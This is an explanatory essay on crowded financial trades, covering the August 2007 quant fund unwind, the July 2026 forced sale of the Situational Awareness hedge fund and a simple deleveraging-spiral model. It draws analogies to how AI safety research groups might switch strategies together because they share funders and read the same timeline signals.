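# Crowded trades in finance and their lessons for AI safety research strategy

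## What a crowded trade is and what could resemble it in AI safety

A crowded trade is a financial position held by so many similar investors that they cannot all exit without moving the price against themselves. The term is used most often about hedge funds, which are private investment funds that may borrow money and bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. Crowding does little visible harm until many holders try to exit in the same week, as in August 2007, when funds with similar mathematical models sold similar shares and lost heavily in a fairly calm market.

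AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its research agendas are not traded on an exchange, but many of its organisations read the same evidence about the speed of AI progress and rely on the same few funders. This raises the question of whether they could all abandon a line of work together, and whether anyone would be worse off if they did. The answer depends on which parts of the financial mechanism cause the harm.

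### How a long/short fund makes money, and how it fails

A long/short fund buys shares it expects to do well (its long positions) and shorts shares it expects to do badly. To short shares, the fund borrows them, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before it has to return them.

A hypothetical fund has $10 million of its investors' money. It buys $40 million of shares in one company, Alder, and sells short $40 million of shares in another, Birch. If both shares fall 5% with the market, the fund loses $2 million on Alder and makes $2 million on Birch, so it breaks even. Such a fund is called "market-neutral". Its profit depends on how Alder performs relative to Birch. If Alder does one percentage point better, the fund makes $400,000, or 4% of its investors' money.

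That 4% comes from leverage, which is a fund's total holdings divided by its investors' own money. Here it is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Without leverage the gaps would be too small to bother with, and they tend to shrink as more funds chase them. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) describes how competition cut the profits of these strategies, and funds borrowed more to keep paying the returns their investors expected. Across all hedge funds, assets grew from $4 trillion in 2013 to roughly $13 trillion in early 2026, and most of the increase came through leverage, according to the International Monetary Fund findings in Reuters' *IMF says hedge funds' market footprint growing, merits closer scrutiny* (2026).

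Real funds hold hundreds of shares, and a rule often picks them. The rule that Khandani and Lo study is simple enough to write in one line. For each of $N$ shares, the weight in today's portfolio is

$$\omega_{i,t} = -\frac{1}{N}\left(R_{i,t-1} - R_{m,t-1}\right)$$

where $R_{i,t-1}$ is the share's return yesterday and $R_{m,t-1}$ is yesterday's average return across all $N$ shares. A share that beat the average gets a negative weight, so the fund shorts it; one that lagged gets a positive weight, so the fund buys it. The weights add up to zero, which makes the portfolio market-neutral. It profits when yesterday's moves partly reverse and loses when they continue, and they do continue when somebody is steadily selling off a large portfolio. Anyone with price data can run this rule, so two managers who have never met can own nearly the same portfolio.

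Suppose Alder falls 2.5% and Birch rises 2.5%. The invented fund loses $2 million and has $8 million left. Its holdings still add up to $80 million, so its leverage has risen from 8 to 10, though the manager has made no trades. The lender allows leverage of no more than 8, so it makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral. The fund has no spare cash, so it has to shrink its holdings to $64 million by selling $7 million of Alder and buying back $9 million of Birch.

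How much a fund loses this way depends on price impact, which is how far a trade of a given size moves the price. Suppose every $10 million of trading moves a price by 0.25%. One fund acting alone pushes each price about 0.2% against itself and loses about $130,000 more. If ten identical funds get the same call on the same day, they trade about $80 million on each side, prices move about 2%, and each fund loses another $1.3 million. These losses put every fund back over the lender's limit, which starts a second round of selling.

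| Investors' money left in each fund | One fund alone | Ten identical funds |
|---|---|---|
| After the first fall in prices | $8.0m | $8.0m |
| After the first forced sale | $7.9m | $6.7m |
| After the second forced sale | $7.9m | $6.0m |
| When the selling stops | $7.9m | $5.4m |

This is a deleveraging spiral, in which losses force sales, sales lower prices, and lower prices force more sales. By the end Alder has dropped another 4%, although nothing about the company has changed. The lender's limit was reasonable for any one fund, but nine other portfolios that the manager could not see made the position dangerous.

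*Trading in Crowded Markets* (2025) cites the economist Jeremy Stein's view that a manager cannot know about the other funds in the same trade, at least not exactly or in real time. The same article notes that managers try to differ from one another, yet often build their portfolios on correlated signals. The funds don't have to be the same size. Bloomberg's *Worries Grow That Hedge Fund Crowding May Amplify Risk in Crisis* describes a scenario from the hedge fund Adapt Investment Managers in which a small team's liquidation topples larger teams in the same trade. The funds that sell in a crisis are also often the usual buyers. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds* that hedge funds ordinarily buy what others want to sell. When they all sell together, part of the normal demand therefore disappears too.

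### What AI safety groups hold

A research group's "position" is a line of work, together with the staff, skills and reputation it has sunk into that work. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and it named five principal supporters. The first listed, Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

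Coefficient is also by far the largest funder of the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts Coefficient's 2025 giving at $409 million and that of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at $60 million. Adding up the bulletin's figures gives Coefficient roughly 70% of the 2025 total and a little over half of the money funders expect to give in 2026. These shares are rough because many of the figures are best guesses, some money appears under two funders, and Coefficient's total includes a fund for global catastrophic risks more broadly.

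These groups read evidence about timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. People revise their timelines when they see a capability signal, a public result such as a benchmark score or the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR publishes (the length of task that a model completes half the time). A handful of organisations produce most of the signals that people quote, and some of them share funders with the groups that act on the results. For example, Epoch AI publishes capability measures, and its *Funders* page lists a general-support grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of the groups that use those measures. This shared funding is not evidence that the measurements are biased.

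Timelines matter because they change which work is worth doing. A small group might have to choose between running courses for university students and writing detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It rates outreach to students as much less valuable in the 2027 case than in the later ones, and detailed plans as most valuable in the 2027 case. A second-year student who takes a course now may not have finished her degree in two years, but in fifteen she could be running a laboratory and training students of her own. The group can use a plan at once, but its techniques may well be obsolete in fifteen years.

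Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that a group that wrongly prepares for short timelines still has time to pivot, whereas a group that wrongly prepares for long ones may not. The exception is work such as community building, which takes years of successive steps and can't be rushed at the end. A group that drops its student courses after an alarming benchmark result can restart them later, but it will have missed the students it would have taught in the meantime.

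Not everyone accepts that short timelines should push people out of slow research. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), a post by Vladimir Nesov, argues that even unfinished work gives humans more research directions they could hand over to AIs once AIs can do research. Forethought expects work aimed at short timelines to build a research community that could take up other problems if AI arrives later. If either is right, a new sign of AI capability gives a group less reason to change direction than the contrast between two-year and fifteen-year timelines suggests.

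### Four conditions of a crowded unwind

To unwind a portfolio is to close it by selling its long positions and buying back its short ones. One fund's unwind becomes a problem for the others only if four conditions hold: the funds' positions overlap, they share a common trigger, those that stay are harmed when others leave, and they are forced to follow. Any of these conditions might not hold among research groups.

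Overlap is the easiest to picture. Khandani and Lo infer that the portfolios that lost most in 2007 were those most similar to the one whose sale started the trouble. For research groups, the overlap that matters is in their assumptions, which their stated topics don't reliably reveal. If a team that tests current models for dangerous behaviour and a team that drafts emergency legislation are both useful only when powerful AI arrives within three years, the same piece of news could make both useless. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) wanted different teams to work under different assumptions, for instance about how closely future systems will resemble present ones, so that at least some of them would turn out to be right. By that standard, a controversial agenda is worth including if it covers assumptions that no other group is exploring. Strategic diversity is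 the spread of a field's effort over approaches that would fail for different reasons, so counting topics does not measure it.

The common trigger may have nothing to do with the merits of the trade. Khandani and Lo suspect that the first seller in 2007 was covering losses in credit markets and sold shares because they were easy to sell. In a research field, the obvious candidates are a capability signal that everybody reads in the same week, which bears on the merits of the work, and a change in a funder's budget or priorities, which may not. To have the same effect, either would have to reach many groups at about the same time and outweigh whatever else they know.

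The analogy is hardest to support when it comes to harm to those who stay. In a market, this harm is automatic because everyone's holding of Alder is valued at the price the last seller accepted. The harm can also spread to other firms. Fortune (2026) reported, from one unnamed source, that the trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July 2026 as the AI-focused hedge fund Situational Awareness "swooned" and dragged down share prices. Research has no such price, so if nine of ten groups stop studying a problem, the tenth group's results are still just as true. The departures would have to harm that group in some other way, perhaps through the loss of collaborators, reviewers, shared software or job applicants, or because funders take them as evidence against the work. The last group might also gain, since people often argue for working on a problem because it is neglected, and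 departures make it more so.

A fund may also be forced to sell. If it faces a margin call, it has to sell even if it still believes in the trade. The research equivalent would be a forced exit, in which a group leaves a line of work because it has lost the money or permission to continue, even if it still values the work. In voluntary switching, the group could have continued but chose not to. A fair test is to ask what the group would have done if it had just received an unrestricted grant.

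The test can be hard to apply. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' own records and could not say whether the first sale followed margin calls, a decision to cut risk or a change in business lines, though they thought a forced sale likely. Cases in research can be unclear too. A director who guesses that a funder has lost interest in a topic, and rewrites the agenda six months before the grant comes up for renewal, has nominally switched voluntarily. The same decision can also be voluntary for a funder and forced for its grantees. The funder changes its mind after reading the evidence, and the grantees, who may have read the same evidence and disagreed, have to leave the topic.

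### When moving together is the right response

Correlated switching, in which many organisations change strategy in the same direction at about the same time, is not in itself a sign of a mistake. If a sound measurement shows that AI is improving faster than people thought, groups whose work needed fifteen years ought to reconsider, and it would be worrying if nobody in the field changed strategy. These groups will all reconsider in the same month because that is when the result came out.

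The trouble comes when the groups share an error. They may all rely on one benchmark with faulty questions, or all read more into a sound result than it supports. Elementary statistics shows what this does to the reassurance that people take from agreement. Suppose that $n$ groups each estimate a date, that each estimate has error variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two groups have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

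$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Averaging ten groups' estimates reduces the variance to 10% of a single estimate's if their errors are independent, but only to 82% if the errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$. At that correlation, ten groups in agreement carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has conclusively measured $\rho$ for AI timelines, but groups that read the same few signals and talk to the same few people should not assume it is low.

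When many people in a field change direction together, an outsider cannot tell at the time whether they share an insight or an error. One clue is whether everyone makes the same move, since good evidence need not call for that. Forethought's note estimates that, provided humans avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more if automated AI research arrives around 2035 than if it arrives by 2027. Leaving aside how likely each date is, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore favour the 2027 case only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.5 points. The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once could do this, while funders mostly could not, because they need time to spend large sums well. If so, the same evidence should move some people to short-timeline work and leave others where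 they are. If a field's researchers, funders and student organisers all make the same switch, they have probably either responded to something besides the evidence or not asked what the evidence means for each of them.

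## Two reconstructed unwinds: August 2007 and July 2026

Outsiders can sometimes work out afterwards why many investors moved at once, because trades leave a record in prices. The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 kept their holdings secret, and so did the banks that lent to them. Khandani and Lo therefore simulated portfolios of the kind those funds probably held and calculated what each would have earned, at first day by day and later minute by minute. If a simulated portfolio loses heavily in a calm market, investors are probably selling similar holdings.

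The July 2026 sale of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet on AI, left a different kind of record. The seller, the buyer and many of the positions are publicly known, but the evidence comes mostly from private letters to investors and news reports based on unnamed sources. The market was also turbulent that month.

### Rebuilding August 2007 from prices

The first simulation uses the one-day contrarian rule, which buys yesterday's losers and shorts yesterday's winners. Khandani and Lo ran it on roughly 3,600 US shares in 2007 and on similar sets back to 1995. They ignored trading costs because they wanted the rule only for measurement.

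The rule's return had been falling, from 0.57% a day in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. A fund would have needed leverage of nearly 8:1 to earn as much in 2006 as in 1998, and their assumption of 8:1 comes from this calculation. The figure is therefore an inference about what funds must have been doing, though according to their second paper, from 2008, ratios between 4:1 and 10:1 were quite common for such funds. The baseline under US rules is $1 of long positions and $1 of shorts for every $1 of capital. This is already 2:1, so leverage of 8:1 multiplies the baseline returns by four.

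| August 2007 | S&P 500 share index | Contrarian rule, baseline | Contrarian rule at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |
| Sum of the five days | +1.57% | −0.43% | −1.72% |

The baseline losses from Tuesday to Thursday add up to 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations measured against the rule's 2006 record. At 8:1 leverage, a fund would have lost more than a quarter of its money in those three days. Friday's gain was even more extreme, at 11.4 standard deviations, so the total for the week looked normal.

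The rule loses money while somebody is selling off a large portfolio, and in the 2008 paper Khandani and Lo work out how the loss depends on how long a trader can wait. Suppose each share's return contains a temporary push from whoever happens to be trading that share, which fades, and a movement common to many shares, which may carry on. After some simplification, the expected profit from holding a contrarian position for $q$ days is roughly

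$$\frac{1-\theta^q}{2} \;-\; \rho\,\frac{1-\rho^q}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\sigma_\nu^2}{\sigma_\lambda^2}\,\sigma^2(\beta)$$

in units of the variance of the temporary pushes, $\sigma_\lambda^2$. The first term is what the rule earns as those pushes fade, and $\theta$ sets how slowly they do so. The second is what it loses by standing in the way of a common movement that continues. Here $\rho$ is the fraction of today's common movement that tends to repeat tomorrow, $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance of that movement, and $\sigma^2(\beta)$ measures how much shares differ in their exposure to it.

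Khandani and Lo illustrate the formula with values they admit are arbitrary ($\theta = 1/2$, a variance ratio of 50 and $\sigma^2(\beta) = 1/16$). If $\rho$ is 0.1, a position has an expected loss of 0.06 when held for one day and an expected gain of 0.14 when held for five. Real prices that week followed a similar pattern. A baseline portfolio of S&P 1500 shares, chosen from Wednesday's price moves, lost 3.99% on Thursday but was up 8.20% after five days.

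The contrarian rule stands in for only one style of fund, so the 2008 paper adds five portfolios based on well-known ways of ranking shares. Three favour companies whose shares are cheap relative to book value, earnings or cash flow. The other two follow momentum. One favours shares whose price has risen over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and the other favours companies whose quarterly earnings have grown unusually fast. At the end of each month, Khandani and Lo sorted the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, into ten groups on each measure. Each portfolio held $1 of the top group and was short $1 of the bottom group.

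The three value portfolios drifted down from the start of July while the momentum portfolios rose. That proves little by itself, because such portfolios drift all the time. Trading volume is better evidence. People closing portfolios like these would have to trade the shares at both extremes of a ranking and could leave the middle alone. For each day, Khandani and Lo therefore fitted

$$TO_i = \gamma + \sum_{f=1}^{5}\delta_f\,\lvert D_{i,f}-5.5\rvert + \eta_i$$

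where $TO_i$ is the fraction of company $i$'s shares that changed hands and $D_{i,f}$ is its group, from 1 to 10, on measure $f$. The middle of the ranking is 5.5, so the term between the bars gives the distance from the middle. In early August the five rankings explained more than 10% of the differences in turnover between companies. Before July 2007 they had not explained even 5% at any point that year. They went on explaining more than 5% through the autumn, so some funds were probably still closing positions long after the newspapers had lost interest.

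The last simulation imitates a market-maker, a trader who buys from people in a hurry to sell, sells to people in a hurry to buy, and profits when the price settles back. Khandani and Lo had records of about 805 million trades from July to September 2007. Every five minutes, their simulated market-maker bought the tenth of shares that had just done worst, shorted the tenth that had just done best, and held both for five minutes. In the last week of July it made about 0.05% per five-minute holding. On 8 August it lost an average of 0.19%, and it made no profit on any day between Friday 3 August and Tuesday 14 August.

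Using a simulation with a result every five minutes, Khandani and Lo find a first burst of selling on Wednesday 1 August, from about 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. A second, longer burst began when the market opened on Monday 6 August and lasted until about 1 p.m., with the heaviest losses among financial shares.

Their 2007 paper had dated the start of the unwind to Tuesday, because the daily rule made money on Monday. On Monday the rule still held positions chosen from Friday's prices. It didn't buy the shares that somebody had been dumping until Monday's close, and it lost money on them on Tuesday.

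### Was anybody forced to sell?

The simulations show that portfolios built in popular ways lost money together and then recovered most of it. They don't show who sold first or why. Khandani and Lo propose that a sudden, probably forced, liquidation of one or more large market-neutral portfolios drove prices down and pushed other funds to sell. They call this the "unwind hypothesis" and warn readers to be as sceptical of it as they are.

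This explanation has decent support. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so the sellers are unlikely to have been ordinary funds that only own shares. Losses were worst among mid-sized companies, where this sort of strategy had the best opportunities, because the largest companies offered too little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk. The timing also fits, since funds take several days after the end of a month to finish valuing their holdings, and managers may have first faced their July losses on mortgage-related investments that week.

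Friday's rebound is the strongest evidence that the selling had little to do with the merits of the strategies. If the funds had discovered that their models no longer worked, there would have been no reason for prices to recover. Khandani and Lo imagine many large funds buying every share whose identification number is odd and shorting every share whose number is even. The strategy is silly, but if one fund has to close its portfolio in a hurry, all the others will lose money. The same would happen with a good strategy, because the losses depend on how many funds hold the position and how fast one of them exits.

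None of this establishes that the first seller had to sell. Khandani and Lo suggested another possibility in 2008. At the start of August 2007, several managers may each have decided to borrow less as a precaution while credit markets were in trouble, without knowing how many others held the same shares. In that version, the selling began with cautious managers reacting to the same news, before anyone received a margin call. Forced selling would have come later, when the losses arrived. This version most resembles correlated switching among research groups, because the first movers had a choice.

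Khandani and Lo's second conjecture is that some of the usual buyers had gone by Wednesday 8 August. Their imaginary market-maker lost money that day on every subset of shares they tried, whether sorted by size, industry or ranking. Yet the turnover figures, except for those on price momentum, looked much as they had earlier in the week. High-speed hedge funds had taken over much of the market-makers' work, but unlike official market-makers they had no duty to keep trading, and they may have stopped after losing money on Monday and Tuesday. The same amount of selling would then have moved prices much further.

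Comparing 2007 with 1998 suggests that the danger had grown. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost heavily on bonds in August 1998, Khandani and Lo find that the contrarian rule's returns were barely affected. By 2007, trouble in mortgages could spread to portfolios of shares that had nothing to do with mortgages. They suggest that by then more firms ran both debt and share strategies, more money was following the share strategies, and those strategies used more borrowing. If the first explanation is right, the two markets were linked by firms that had holdings in both and needed cash.

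### Who got their money back

A fund leveraged 8:1 that kept the dollar size of its positions fixed all week would have lost only 1.72%. But it would have needed a very patient lender, because by Thursday night it would have had about $75 left of every $100 it started with. It would still have held $800 of positions against that $75, a leverage ratio of nearly 11:1.

Most lenders and most managers would not have accepted that. Applying the daily returns in the table to funds that reacted differently gives a rough idea of what caution cost them:

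| What the fund did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept its positions the same size | −1.7% |
| Trimmed them daily to stay at 8:1 | −5.5% |
| As above, then went down to 4:1 on Wednesday night | −9% |
| As above, but went down to 4:1 on Thursday night | −15% |
| As above, but sold everything on Thursday night | −24% |

These figures leave out the cost of selling, so the funds that cut their positions did somewhat worse than shown. They also take the week's prices as given, although the funds' own selling helped to set them. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk before Thursday "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". A manager on Wednesday night could not have known that the rebound was two days away, and five more days like Wednesday would have cost a fund that stayed at 8:1 almost half of its remaining capital.

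The real funds' results varied widely. According to press reports that Khandani and Lo collected, one fund at Highbridge Capital Management was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. A key fund at Renaissance Technologies had lost 8.7%. Some quantitative managers collapsed, according to the 2008 paper, and funds that had cut their positions missed part of Friday's rebound. Investors with longer horizons did much better, and many made money over August as a whole. By the close on Monday 13 August, all five of the simulated value and momentum portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of the 8th, but funds that had sold in between did not recover the money they lost by selling.

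### The sale of Situational Awareness

In July 2007, just before the quantitative funds got into trouble, the investment firm Citadel bought the portfolio of Sowood Capital Management, a fund that had lost more than half its money. In 2026, Citadel made a similar purchase from a fund whose whole strategy was based on a forecast about AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputed. He then published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) might arrive within years. That year he also started a hedge fund of the same name. He had no professional investing experience, according to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street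 watching?* (2026).

The fund expected more capable AI to require an enormous build-out of chips, memory, data centres and power stations, making their suppliers more valuable. So it bought shares in memory makers such as Micron, SK Hynix and Sandisk, and in data-centre companies such as Nebius and CoreWeave. It also shorted software companies, including Adobe. These trades did very well at first. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* reports that the fund started with about $225 million and gained 439% in the first half of 2026.

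It did this with borrowed money, though how much is unclear. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the fund had leverage of three to four times, and explains this as three to four dollars of borrowing for each dollar of capital. These measures differ, because a fund that borrows three dollars for each dollar of its own and buys shares with all four has leverage of four, before counting short positions.

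Either figure is well below the 8:1 of the simulated fund in 2007, but Situational Awareness's portfolio was much more concentrated. The contrarian rule spread its money over thousands of shares, and on a typical day in 2006 it moved by about half a percent before borrowing. Three companies (Sandisk, Micron and Bloom Energy, which makes power equipment) made up about 66% of Situational Awareness's portfolio, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*. Sandisk's share price fell 56% in barely a month. A fund that owns shares worth four times its capital, with no offsetting positions, loses all its capital if they fall 25%.

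In July, investors began to doubt that the vast spending on AI would pay off. The shares the fund owned fell and the software shares it had shorted rose, so it lost money on both. On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors that it was one of the best times to buy since early 2025, and invited them to add money on 1 August.

The fund didn't last that long in its existing form. Roytburg, again drawing on the Journal, reports that banks demanded more collateral, Aschenbrenner sold shares to raise it, and his selling pushed prices down further. Rival traders had worked out what he owned and were shorting it, betting that he would have to sell. He compared the process to a bank run, with "vulnerability begetting more vulnerability".

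By Wednesday 29 July he was looking for buyers. Bloomberg reported that he offered the investment firms Sequoia and Greenoaks a share of his private holdings, including $3.5 billion of his stake in the AI company Anthropic, though a spokesman told CNBC that reports of an attempt to sell the Anthropic stake were "not accurate". Citadel and its rival Millennium competed for the public shares. Before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, Citadel bought most of them in a single block, at more than 10% below the market price. If a fund has borrowed enough to hold assets worth four times its capital, selling them all at a 10% discount costs it 40% of that capital. Selling the shares gradually on the open market might have cost even more, since the fund's own sales were already moving prices.

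Early reports disagreed about whether the lenders had made formal margin calls. The Business Times' *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (2026), a Reuters story from the day of the sale, described this as unclear, while CNBC and the Journal reported that they had. The Journal repeated this in November after seeing a letter to investors, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). The lenders probably did make formal calls. Even without them, the manager would have been close to a forced exit, because the Reuters sources also described a fund that had to raise new money or sell everything.

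Reports also differ on the fund's size. The Business Times puts it at about $20 billion earlier and roughly $10 billion after the sale. CNBC, which The Next Web and The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* cite, reported a peak of $45 billion. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund lost 67% in July. If it ended the month with $10 billion and nobody added or withdrew money, it started July with about $30 billion, which matches neither the $20 billion nor the $45 billion figure. Some of these numbers may include borrowed money, or may be out of date.

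The percentage returns are much more consistent with each other. A dollar invested at the start of 2026 would have grown to $5.39 by the end of June, shrunk to about $1.80 by the end of July, and been worth about $1.89 at the end of September. The fund reported a gain of 88.5% for the year to that point but a loss of 65% for the third quarter, which is what an investor who joined on 1 July would have lost.

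### A crowd, or one overleveraged fund?

Many commentators first compared the fund to Archegos, Bill Hwang's investment firm, which collapsed in 2021 after borrowing heavily to buy shares in a few companies. Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* calls the sale a sequel to that affair. On this reading, the fund caused its own troubles. It had very few staff (eight employees in one report, about 20 in another), a handful of huge positions and a lot of debt. If it had borrowed nothing, it would still have had a terrible July, but no bank could have forced it to sell.

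That surely explains why this fund had to leave, but many others were in trouble too. The Business Times reported that hedge funds around the world were suffering their largest monthly losses on record from crowded bets on AI. Goldman Sachs told clients that funds in Asia that pick shares to buy and to short were down 18.6% on average by 28 July, two days before Citadel's purchase. Morgan Stanley told its clients that such funds were rushing out of AI shares, and that they were selling long positions and buying back short ones in roughly equal amounts. An unwind of many similar portfolios should look like this, and it would also explain why software shares rose as chip shares fell.

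The same price moves could also have happened because investors decided that AI would earn less than they had hoped. That would make chip makers less valuable and the software companies that AI was expected to replace more valuable. In August 2007, no news gave investors a reason to mark down one half of the contrarian portfolio and mark up the other, so Khandani and Lo could infer that somebody was liquidating. In July 2026 there was such news, so nobody can tell from prices alone how much of the fall came from the news and how much from the selling.

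The Next Web reports that SK Hynix and other shares the fund had sold jumped the day after the sale. According to Asianet Newsable's secondhand account of a letter to Citadel's investors, Citadel then got rid of more than 80% of the risk it had taken on, in nearly 100 large trades worth over $4 billion, and its main fund made 5.94% in July, its best month since 2022. The rebound and Citadel's gain suggest that the selling had pushed prices lower than the news alone justified, as in 2007. But the evidence is weaker than it was then, because the recovery was partial and many of the same shares fell again in October.

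Situational Awareness was probably the most exposed fund in a real crowd. Its borrowing and its few enormous positions explain why it, rather than another fund, had to sell almost everything. The crowd helps explain why its longs and shorts lost money in the same month, and why its sales could hurt others.

The funds' positions were also easier to see in 2026 than in 2007. In 2007 managers couldn't tell how many others held the same positions. In 2026 investors were combing through Aschenbrenner's quarterly filings for clues to the next big AI trade, so both his imitators and the traders betting on a forced sale had a fair idea of what he owned. More disclosure, which people often propose as a remedy for crowding, would have helped managers see the danger in 2007, but in 2026 it seems to have helped those traders.

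### The thesis outlasted the position

The Decoder argues that Aschenbrenner may well be right about AI, since the build-out he predicted is happening, and that borrowing was his undoing. This is a fair point, but it combines several claims that can fail separately. The first is that AI will keep improving quickly, the second is that this will require a great many chips and power stations, and the third is that the companies supplying them are worth more than their current share price. The third doesn't follow from the first two if investors have already paid for the growth. Borrowing added a fourth claim, that the shares would not fall too far on the way up. This last claim was false, which was enough for the fund to lose its portfolio even if the other three were true.

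July's events are therefore very weak evidence against the first two claims, and they don't support them either, because one bad month can't settle a thesis about the next ten years. An investor who has lost her position can always say that she was merely early. The events did weaken the third claim somewhat, because investors were worried about whether AI spending would earn a return, and that directly affects what a memory maker is worth.

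Aschenbrenner seems not to have changed his mind. The fund resumed trading public shares in September, and by the end of that month it owned more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power for AI, and smaller stakes in similar companies. It also held call options (rights to buy shares later at a set price) on Nebius, Sandisk and Bloom Energy. The buyer of a call option can lose only what she paid for it, so a fall in the shares cannot by itself cause a margin call. Holding options would fit the more cautious approach to risk that he had promised his investors, though the filings don't include his reasons.

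In October SharonAI fell 58% and Nebius 35%. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* points out that the filings show only what the fund held on 30 September, so it may have sold before the fall.

An exit like the one in July is therefore poor evidence of what the seller believes. Anyone who took the 30 July sale to mean that Aschenbrenner had lost faith in rapid AI progress would have been proved wrong within two months. The same mistake is easy to make about a research group that drops a topic when its grant runs out.

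The fund kept its stake in Anthropic, worth about $5 billion, which rested on much the same view of AI as the shares it had to sell. According to The Business Times, Citadel took over the part of the public portfolio that the fund had financed with loans. The Anthropic stake was also private, so it had no market price for a bank to check each morning. Khandani and Lo had noticed in 2007 that it matters how often lenders see prices. A lender who sees them all day can demand cash the first time a portfolio drops 20%, even if it recovers within the hour, whereas a lender who sees a monthly valuation may never learn of the drop. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so the stake now has a daily market price. If the fund ever borrows against it, a fall in that price could force the fund to sell the stake too.

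## Financial models of forced selling and shared risk rules

A model can show what would have happened to the funds of August 2007 and July 2026 with less debt or fewer imitators, because its author can remove the borrowing, or half the funds, and run the crisis again. Prices from those months cannot show this. The comparison matters for a field such as AI safety research, which has no share prices and little debt.

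### The deleveraging spiral, step by step

Suppose $N$ funds own the same stock. Each fund's holdings are worth $A$, and each fund keeps its leverage at $L$, so $A/L$ is its investors' money and the rest is borrowed. The price then falls by a small fraction $x$.

1. Each fund's holdings lose $Ax$. Its debt stays the same, so its investors bear the whole loss and have $A/L - Ax$ left.
2. At leverage $L$, that money can support holdings of only $L(A/L - Ax)$, or $A - LAx$.
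3. The fund still owns $A - Ax$, so it has to sell the difference, which is $(L-1)Ax$.
4. All $N$ funds do this, so they sell $NA(L-1)x$ between them. If each unit of sales lowers the price by a fraction $k$, the price falls by a further $NA(L-1)kx$.

Every fall therefore causes another fall that is $r$ times as large, where

$$r = N A (L-1) k$$

If $r$ is below 1, the rounds get smaller and add up to a total fall of $x/(1-r)$.

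If each fund holds $50 million of shares at a leverage of 5, and every $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.02%, a 2% fall costs each fund $1 million of its investors' $10 million. Each fund then has to sell $4 million of shares to return to that leverage. Ten funds sell $40 million, which lowers the price by another 0.8%. The ratio of each fall to the one before is 0.4, so the 2% shock ends up as a fall of about 3.3%. With twenty-five funds, the ratio is 1.0, so each fall is as large as the one before and the spiral does not die out.

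This is a crude model. The funds are identical, own one share, keep no spare cash and sell at once. Price impact is proportional to sales, and nobody from outside buys when the share gets cheap. The formula also treats every fund's holdings as fixed at $A$, although the funds are busy selling them. That last simplification is easy to remove by recalculating the holdings after each round:

| Number of funds | Ratio $r$ at the start | Total fall by the formula | Total fall if holdings shrink | Left of each fund's $10m |
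|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2.1% | 2.1% | $9.0m |
| 10 | 0.4 | 3.3% | 3.2% | $8.5m |
| 25 | 1.0 | no limit | 9.8% | $5.9m |
| 50 | 2.0 | no limit | 33% | $0.9m |

Losses rise less abruptly at a ratio of 1 than the formula suggests, because funds that have already sold most of their shares have little left to sell. Small shocks still start to cause severe losses around that ratio. With twenty-five funds, a 2% fall grows to nearly five times that size, and with fifty, the funds' own selling almost wipes them out.

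Leverage matters more than it appears to in the formula, because a fund that borrows more also holds more. If each fund has a fixed amount $E$ of its investors' money, then $A = LE$ and the ratio becomes $NEL(L-1)k$. Cutting leverage from 5 to 2 reduces $L(L-1)$ from 20 to 2, so the twenty-five funds would have a ratio of 0.1 instead of 1.0. At leverage of 1 the ratio is zero, because an unleveraged fund loses money when the price falls but has no lender to repay and can wait. Market-neutral funds like those of 2007 are slightly worse off than in the formula, because their total holdings don't shrink when prices move against them. They have to trade $L$ times their loss rather than $L-1$ times.

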